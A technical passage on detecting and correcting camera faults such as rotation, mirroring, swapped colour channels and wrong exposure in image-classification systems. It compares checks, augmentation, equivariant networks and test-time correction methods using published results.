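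A fixed camera is an easier case because every picture has the same fault. If the detector is wrong on 3% of pictures and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five pictures will wrongly report a correctly mounted camera as turned about once in 4,000 votes. In practice the errors won't be independent, because all five pictures share a background. A detector that gets a tiled wall wrong once may get it wrong every time, so the installer should test the detector on that view first.

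A detector that distinguishes only the four turns will probably also mistake a vertical flip for a 180° turn, because the picture looks upside down. Undoing that turn leaves the picture upright but mirrored.

Orientation is easier to detect in images that contain text. *PP-LCNet_x1_0_doc_ori*, a 7 MB network for scanned documents and identity cards, has a developer-reported average accuracy of 99.06% across the four orientations. General multimodal models seem less suited to detecting orientation, since they had trouble with quarter turns in tests by Niu and colleagues.

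Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate any rotation angle, which could help detect cameras that hang slightly crooked. The best network had a mean error of 3.76° on everyday photographs from the COCO collection, compared with 6.09° for the strongest earlier model. Rare large errors could account for most of that mean, since getting one picture in 50 wrong by 180° would add 3.6°. For a fixed camera, the median of the estimates from many pictures would be safer.

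Woehrer also found a flaw in the usual way of testing such detectors. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. When researchers rotate a stored photograph to make a test picture, the grid rotates too, and some networks had learned to estimate the angle from the grid instead of the scene. A picture from a crooked camera has a straight grid, because the camera compresses the picture after taking it. Compressing the training pictures again after rotating them suppressed the networks' reliance on the grid, and the 3.76° figure comes from networks trained this way.

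Mirrored pictures are the hardest to detect. The network that Lin and colleagues trained on photographs of people correctly classified 80% of such photographs, but only 59% of general ones. Combining its answers across many pictures helps, but at 59% accuracy it takes about 270 unrelated pictures to get three standard errors from an even split, compared with 16 at 80%. Writing was the network's strongest clue, so an ordinary sign on the wall may be a better check than a trained detector. For a camera with no writing or people in view, the practical choices are the test chart and a stored reference view.

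### Metadata

Metadata can prevent a fault without any pixel statistics, if it exists and is correct. Dakkak and colleagues proposed that each trained network come with a text file called a manifest. The one for Inception-v3 specifies RGB order, a picture size of 299 × 299, and normalisation by subtracting 127.5 from every value and then dividing by 127.5, which gives a range of −1 to 1. It also lists the steps in order, because cropping before resizing gives a different result from resizing before cropping.

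A manifest describes the input the network needs, so the camera software has to describe its output in the same terms. A program can then compare the two and stop if they differ, so that a mismatch doesn't go unnoticed. It can also check the declared range against the images themselves. If the range should be −1 to 1 and no value in 100 varied pictures is below zero, the code has probably supplied 0 to 1.

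The orientation tag in photographs is less dependable. Swami and colleagues report that some editing programs delete the tag, and others rotate the pixels but leave the old tag unchanged. The sensor that sets the tag also fails when the camera points at the ground, as when someone photographs a document on a table. Shi and Gong found 34 sideways photographs in ETH3D, a standard collection for 3D reconstruction. The original camera files tag all 34 as upright, and the copies researchers use have no tag. In another collection, one of 812 photographs was stored upright with a tag that would turn it sideways.

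A correct tag doesn't help if the software ignores it. In October 2026, Shi and Gong checked the official image loaders of five recent models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs, and four of the five ignored the tag. Shi and Gong recommend applying the tag where it exists and using a detector where it is missing or unreliable. For extra safety, a program could check both and ask a person whenever they disagree.

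Some cameras contain a motion sensor that measures gravity, and ML-EXray can log its readings alongside the pictures. These readings would reveal an upside-down camera even in complete darkness. They can't show whether the "flip" and "mirror" settings have already corrected the picture, so the program needs those settings too.

### Matching checks to faults

An ordinary reliability analysis of the camera would lead to few of these checks. Ceccarelli and Secci listed 26 ways in which the five main parts of a vehicle camera (lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image processor) can fail. One is a brightness fault, in which a broken shutter or iris produces anything from a black picture to a white one. They note that software can easily detect a fully black or white picture but can hardly recover it, while it can partly correct milder errors.

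Two of their colour faults resemble a channel swap. A defective Bayer filter, the mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor, gives wrong colours, and they simulate this with a grey picture. If the mosaic isn't combined into full colours, the picture is greenish. Colour averages should reveal both faults, because a grey picture has three equal averages and a green cast raises the green average. Wind can also move the lens and shift the picture, though they consider this very rare on vehicles.

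The list omits upside-down mounting and swapped channels, presumably because neither involves a broken camera part. Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the data to rank the failures by risk. They found a remedy for nearly every individual failure but no approach that covered them all.

The next table sets the checks against the faults.

| Check | Mirrored | Turned or upside down | Red and blue swapped | Wrong exposure | What it misses |
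|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs, same picture | if software did it | if software did it | if software did it | no | faults in the camera or its mounting |
| Test chart | yes | yes | yes | in the light of that moment | later changes |
| Stored reference view | yes | yes | if compared in colour | large changes | moving cameras, symmetric scenes, dark nights |
| Red and blue averages | no | no | yes | no | grey scenes, black-and-white night mode |
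| Brightness and clipping | no | no | hardly | yes | faults that look like a normal change of scene |
| Orientation detector | no | yes | no | no | views with no clear top |
| Metadata | if recorded | if recorded | if recorded | if settings reach their limits | missing or wrong entries |

### What to check once and what to keep checking

Channel order and value range change only when somebody changes the software, and mirroring changes only when somebody changes a setting, so a check at installation is enough until one of these changes. The installer should compare the two programs and photograph the chart before the system goes into use, and somebody should repeat both checks after every update, factory reset or camera replacement. The OpenCV user whose photograph turned on its side after a minor update would have found the fault this way within minutes.

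Light changes by the hour, and a knock or a gust of wind can move a camera at any time, so brightness, clipping and the match with the reference view need continuous checks. These checks take little computing time. Ma and colleagues' monitor processed 1,000 high-definition frames in 0.79 seconds on an ordinary processor. Pictures from users' phones can each have a different orientation, so the program has to check the orientation tag on every picture.

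A continuous monitor has to ignore normal changes but still catch faults. Ma and colleagues suppress alarms for a short time after a sudden change in brightness, such as somebody switching on a lamp. Without this suppression, the share of false alarms in such clips rose from 22% to 77%. The full monitor raised no false alarms in nine hours of ordinary surveillance video, but nine hours is a short test, so the result is still compatible with up to eight false alarms a day.

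The reference also has to follow the seasons and the time of day. If the program updates it with every new picture, a lasting fault gradually becomes part of the reference and the alarm stops. When Ma and colleagues let their monitor update this way, it absorbed a covered lens into the reference without raising the alarm. Their remedy is to update the reference only with frames that raised no alarm. This works for sudden faults, but if a lens clouds over during a year, its pictures may never differ enough from the previous week's to set off an alarm. The operator should therefore also keep the original frame from installation and occasionally compare new pictures with it.

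## Is it better to train the classifier to tolerate the fault or to correct the image?

Correcting the image is better when a fixed camera has a known flip, rotation or colour swap, because it restores the picture exactly and the classifier can keep using orientation and colour. Training the classifier to tolerate faults is more useful when pictures arrive with different, unknown faults, as they do from users' phones, or when the fault is small, such as a slight tilt. Neither method recovers clipped detail, which requires taking another photograph with better camera settings.

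### Training on altered pictures

Developers usually make a classifier tolerant through augmentation. They already mirror training images, and they can also rotate them by random multiples of 90 degrees, shuffle their colour channels or multiply their pixel values by a random factor. Nobody has to identify the fault later, the trained network runs as fast as before, and it can handle a mix of upright and upside-down images.

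Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, measured the benefit and the drawback of training a classifier to tolerate colour changes. They trained small ResNets with and without colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of the training pictures. They then shifted every hue in the test pictures by the same angle and averaged the accuracy over angles from −180° to 180°. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on ImageNet and on a set of pictures of 102 kinds of flower. The equivariant network has extra copies of its filters, which are explained in the next part.

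| Training | ImageNet, normal | ImageNet, hue-shifted | Flowers, normal | Flowers, hue-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.7 | 54.7 | 66.8 | 13.4 |
| Colour jitter | 69.4 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| Equivariant network | 70.0 | 62.3 | 68.4 | 33.3 |
| Equivariant network and jitter | 69.4 | 68.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |

On ImageNet, training with colour jitter recovers 12 of the 15 lost points of accuracy and lowers accuracy on normal pictures by only 0.3 points. On the flower collection, it even improves accuracy on normal pictures, probably because the collection is small and the altered copies effectively enlarge it.

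A red-blue swap reflects the colour wheel instead of rotating it as a hue shift does, so the colours within one picture move by different angles. Jitter should still help against the swap, but perhaps less than the table suggests. A developer worried about this fault can swap red and blue in half of the training pictures.

Augmentation doesn't always work this well. Rotating images by 90 degrees badly reduced the performance of the neural networks for phones that Qiu and colleagues tested, though the training data for most of them reportedly included rotated images.

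### A network with turned copies of its filters

An ordinary network has to learn an upside-down version of each filter from examples. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) describes a network with these versions built in. The network is equivariant to quarter turns, which means that rotating the input by a quarter turn only rotates and reorders the network's internal responses.

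Write $R$ for a clockwise quarter turn and $k$ for a filter. The first layer applies four copies of the filter, $k$, $Rk$, $R^2k$ and $R^3k$, to the picture $x$. This gives four maps of responses, $y_j = (R^jk) * x$, with $j$ running from 0 to 3. If the picture is on its side, the maps become

$$(R^jk) * (Rx) = R\big((R^{j-1}k) * x\big) = R\,y_{j-1}$$

with $y_{-1}$ standing for $y_3$. These are the same four maps as before, each turned and moved along by one place.

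After ReLU, the four copies of the 3 × 3 filter for bright sky above dark ground give 450, 0, 0 and 0 on the upright picture, and 0, 0, 450 and 0 on the upside-down one. The response to the edge is still 450, but it moves from first to third place in the list.

The next layer has to treat this list consistently, so each of its filters has four slices, one per map. Each turned copy of a filter turns all four slices and moves them along by one place. The same rule holds in every layer. After the last layer, the network keeps the largest of the four responses, which is the same whichever way up the picture was.

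On 50,000 handwritten digits, each turned by a random angle, this design lowered the error rate from 5.0% to 2.3% with about the same number of weights. A version that kept only the largest response after every layer had an error rate of 3.2%. It discards the orientation of each part too early, so later layers can't detect whether the parts fit together. Cohen and Welling also tested a design with eight copies, covering turns and mirroring, on small photographs of mostly upright objects. It lowered the error rate of a 44-layer ResNet from 9.5% to 6.5%, so built-in symmetry can help even when the pictures are not turned.

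The design suits subjects with no natural top, such as tissue under a microscope. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a deeper network of this kind for tissue slides. However, the guarantee covers quarter turns but not a camera that hangs 10° crooked. A developer also has to train the network from scratch, so the design doesn't help with a ready-made network.

Lengyel and colleagues applied the same idea to colour by using three copies of each filter, with their colour weights spaced a third of the colour wheel apart. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends it to saturation and brightness. Two copies of each first-layer filter would be enough for a red-blue swap, the original and one with its red and blue weights exchanged.

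### What indifference costs

If a network gives the same label to a picture and to its 180° turn, it can't tell a printed 6 from a printed 9. Training can't fix this, because each digit is the other turned upside down. On handwritten digits, a network that could only guess between 6 and 9 would get about 10% of all digits wrong, since the two make up about a fifth of them. The actual error rate of 2.3% shows that most handwritten sixes differ from an upside-down nine in some detail of shape.

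A network made to ignore mirroring also can't tell left arrows from right arrows, and one made to ignore colour can't use it to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Lengyel and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in an extreme case. Their networks had to name both a digit and its colour (red, green or blue), and some combinations were rare in training. An ordinary network got 72% right and a colour-equivariant one got 91%. A network given only grey pictures got 24%, and an equivariant one that discarded the colour information at the end got 29%. A network that recognised every digit but had no colour information could get at most a third right.

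The gap between 91% and 29% comes from where in the network the output stops depending on colour. An equivariant network preserves colour information through its layers, so the last layer can still use it. But a network that can still distinguish red from blue will also make errors when the two are swapped. Full protection against a fault therefore requires discarding the information that the fault changes.

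Before adding an augmentation, a developer should check whether it could make an image of one labelled class look like another. Rotating the images is harmless for a fruit classifier, but shuffling the colour channels would keep it from learning to use colour, its best evidence.

### Does tolerance hide the fault from a monitor?

Training the classifier to tolerate a fault hides that fault from a monitor that uses only the classifier's outputs. If the network returns the same scores for rotated images, Sun and Lampert's test can't detect the rotation, as already happens with mirroring.

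If the classifier tolerates the fault perfectly, its labels don't change, so the fault doesn't affect its results. But the camera is still upside down, and the fault becomes apparent when somebody installs a less tolerant network or uses the same pictures for another purpose, such as reading the text on packets.

Partial tolerance is riskier, because confidence may recover more than accuracy does. It also slows detection, because the test needs more pictures to detect a smaller change in the scores. How much augmentation shrinks that change is unknown, because Sun and Lampert did not compare networks trained in different ways. Checks on the images work equally well whether or not the classifier is tolerant, so a team that trains for tolerance should keep them.

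### Training with real changes of exposure

Most augmentation alters stored pictures by computer. Baek and colleagues tested whether this prepares a network for a real camera. They further trained an already trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using six recipes that all included random crops and mirroring. The "basic" alterations change colours or reduce the number of brightness levels. The "advanced" ones add two stronger methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through altered image-processing networks, and AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture. For the recipes with real photographs, they replaced half of the training pictures with ImageNet-ES photographs taken at many camera settings, leaving out those too distorted to recognise.

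The table gives the percentage of correct labels on normal pictures, on pictures digitally corrupted with blur, noise and similar defects, and on other ImageNet-ES photographs.

| Training | Normal | Digitally corrupted | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic and advanced | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Plain, with real exposures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
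| Basic, with real exposures | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Basic and advanced, with real exposures | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on digitally corrupted pictures from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on real photographs fell from 50.4% to 49.1%. The fall could be chance, since all the test photographs show the same 1,000 pictures. But a developer who looked only at the digital test would have expected a clear gain on real photographs. Adding real exposures to plain training raised accuracy on real photographs from 49.6% to 55.8%.

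Some of that gain may have nothing to do with exposure. The training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room, so the network could also have learned what a photographed screen looks like. Digital augmentation may still help with camera faults. Another ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, averaged 61.4% over the manual settings, against 50.2% for the standard version. Its original training used a much larger set of pictures, so the whole difference can't be attributed to augmentation. In Hu and Shi's tests, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix did better than the ordinary one on tinted pictures, though tinting is closer to a digital alteration than to a wrong exposure.

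Even the best training recipe gives accuracy far below the 80% that the standard ResNet-50 reached at the best camera setting. Training can adapt a network to dark pictures, but it can't supply detail that the sensor never recorded, as Liu and colleagues found with their car detectors.

### Undoing a known fault

Once somebody knows that a camera is upside down or that red and blue are swapped, one line of code restores every picture exactly. The classifier then works at full accuracy without retraining, because it receives the kind of picture it was trained on. In a nearly direct comparison for the colour swap, Li, Cai and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost accuracy by swapping the channels back, whereas retraining ResNet-50 on 500 labelled pictures recovered 18% of it.

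A permanent correction can itself become a fault. If developers add a 180° rotation to their code and a technician later remounts the camera the right way up, the code will turn good images upside down. The same happens if a software update starts applying an orientation tag that the developers' code already applies. A network trained to tolerate the fault avoids this problem. A correction should run only when a check shows it is needed, or somebody should photograph the test chart again after every change to the camera or software.

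### Picking the most typical version

When the fault differs from picture to picture, a program can try several versions of each and keep the most typical one. Researchers call this canonicalization. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, do it with models that have seen huge numbers of ordinary photographs. Their method, FoCAL, gives each version $t(x)$ of the picture a score $E$, called its energy, and keeps the version with the lowest:

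$$t^* = \arg\min_{t}\, E(t(x))$$

For ImageNet, the score comes from CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches the name of each class. With $s_c$ for the match with class $c$,

$$E(x) = \text{mean}_c\, s_c(x) - 0.5\,\max_c\, s_c(x)$$

The energy is low when one class matches much better than the rest. Suppose an upright picture of a cup has matches of 0.30 (cup), 0.15 (lamp) and 0.15 (chair). Its energy is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. When the picture is upside down, the matches are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, and the energy is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. The program therefore keeps the upright version and passes it to the classifier. In some other tests, Singhal and colleagues added a score from an image generator, which can predict the noise added to a typical picture more accurately than the noise added to an odd one.

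The next table shows the results on ImageNet. The turned pictures had one of eight random orientations, 45° apart.

| Classifier | Upright, as is | Upright, after FoCAL | Turned, as is | Turned, after FoCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 |

FoCAL recovers 7 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on rotated images. Correcting each image by its true angle would have given ResNet-50 an accuracy of 70.8%, slightly below its accuracy on upright images because diagonal rotations cut off the corners.

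FoCAL also beats a simpler method, which runs the classifier on several versions of the image and averages the outputs. On rotated images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, CLIP scored 50.6% on its own, 61.7% with averaging and 76.2% with FoCAL. Averaging includes the badly rotated versions, which pull the result towards wrong labels.

Comparisons between FoCAL and rotation augmentation give mixed results. On rotated CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-50 scored 82.2% with FoCAL and 74.1% with augmentation. On upright images from another dataset, STL10, augmentation scored higher, with 98.1% against 96.2% for FoCAL. The comparison is not quite fair because the classifiers used with FoCAL were trained with a different procedure.

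FoCAL can also search over colours and contrast. It raised CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points on pictures with a colour cast and by 4.1 points on pictures with altered contrast. But it favours typical colours, which are not always the true ones, so it might well make an unripe tomato look ripe. On a test of colour correction, its median error was 6.4°, compared with 1.3° for a specialised method.

Like a network trained to tolerate rotation, a program that picks the most typical rotated version of an image can't distinguish a printed 6 from a printed 9. Both digits produce the same set of rotated versions, so the program picks the same one for both and the classifier gives them the same label. To tell them apart, the correction must use information from outside the picture, such as the orientation tag, a test chart or a stored reference view.

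### When the program corrects a good picture

FoCAL lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on upright pictures by 8.9 points, because it sometimes turns a picture that needed no turning. Whether it is worth using depends on how many pictures are turned. If a share $q$ of them arrives in a random orientation, the gain outweighs the loss only when

$$13.4\,q > 8.9\,(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above 40%. For CLIP, the threshold is 22%. In a stream of phone photographs of which 1% are sideways, applying FoCAL to every picture would do far more harm than good. CLIP has less to lose because it copes better with turned pictures in the first place, so some tolerance in the classifier makes a wrong correction less costly.

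Dedicated orientation detectors make fewer mistakes. With the best detector in Shi and Gong's tests, correcting the images improves overall accuracy once more than about 3% of them are sideways, if rotating an upright image by mistake reduces the classifier's accuracy about as much as leaving a sideways one uncorrected.

Singhal and colleagues suggest correcting a picture only when necessary. In a preliminary experiment, they distinguished upright pictures from turned ones with 95% accuracy by comparing each picture's energy with that of the same picture rotated 90 degrees each way. Skipping unnecessary corrections would also save time, since trying eight orientations took about half a second per picture on an older graphics card and searching 35 colour versions took five seconds.

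For a fixed camera, a program can average the energies over a few hundred pictures and choose one rotation for all of them, so that an occasional odd picture hardly affects the choice. Singhal and colleagues did not test this.

### Letting the classifier choose the exposure

The equivalent for exposure is to take several photographs at different settings and keep the best one. Baek and colleagues built Lens, which runs the classifier on every shot and keeps the one with the highest confidence score. If three shots of a cup give "cup" at 0.45, "cup" at 0.80 and "web site" at 0.60, Lens keeps the second.

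The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-ES ("Screen") and ImageNet-ES-Diverse ("Prints"). "Ideal choice" counts a picture as correct if the classifier was right on at least one of the 27 shots.

| Collection and network | Automatic exposure | Lens | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, ResNet-50 | 32.1 | 78.6 | 92.4 |
| Screen, average of 12 networks | 59.8 | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| Prints, ResNet-50 | 17.6 | 43.3 | 63.1 |
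| Prints, average of 12 networks | 34.2 | 59.8 | 77.3 |

Adapting the network did much worse than using Lens. With automatic exposure, a smaller ResNet classified 39.2% of the screen photographs correctly. Lens raised this to 73.8%, while three methods that adjust the network's internal rescaling to the current pictures lowered it to between 30.7% and 34.2%.

These gains are probably much larger than you would get with an ordinary camera, because automatic exposure did unusually badly on both collections. On Yuan and colleagues' large, sharp prints, even an ideal choice among the 27 settings would have added only 8 points.

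A single good manual setting can also match Lens if the light is steady. On the screen photographs, ResNet-50 did slightly better at its best manual setting than with Lens. Finding that setting takes labelled pictures, which Lens doesn't need, and the setting may fail when the light changes. A fixed setting may be enough for a camera in a room with constant lighting if the installer can label a few hundred of its pictures.

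The gap between Lens and the ideal choice comes from confident mistakes. In the example, a nearly black shot labelled "web site" at 0.85 would have beaten the good shot of the cup. Lens can choose a worse photograph over one that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Discarding shots that are mostly black or white before comparing the scores should prevent the worst cases. Replacing the confidence score with any of four out-of-distribution scores made the choice worse. For the smaller ResNet, even the best of the four was about 20 points worse than confidence.

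Taking several shots also takes time. All 27 settings took 2.4 seconds per scene, and an object on a fast conveyor belt may be gone before the last shot. Using only the 18 fastest settings cut the time to 0.16 seconds. This barely lowered the smaller ResNet's accuracy on the bright screen, but on the prints its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because dim scenes need the slow shots.

### Combining the two

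Correcting the image and training the classifier to tolerate the fault can also work together. With Lens, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 83.1% on the screen photographs, compared with 78.6% for the standard version, and 65.1% on the prints, compared with 43.3%. The benefit was smaller for rotated pictures. Singhal and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 that scored 72.0% on these with rotation augmentation alone, 72.1% with FoCAL alone and 73.2% with both.
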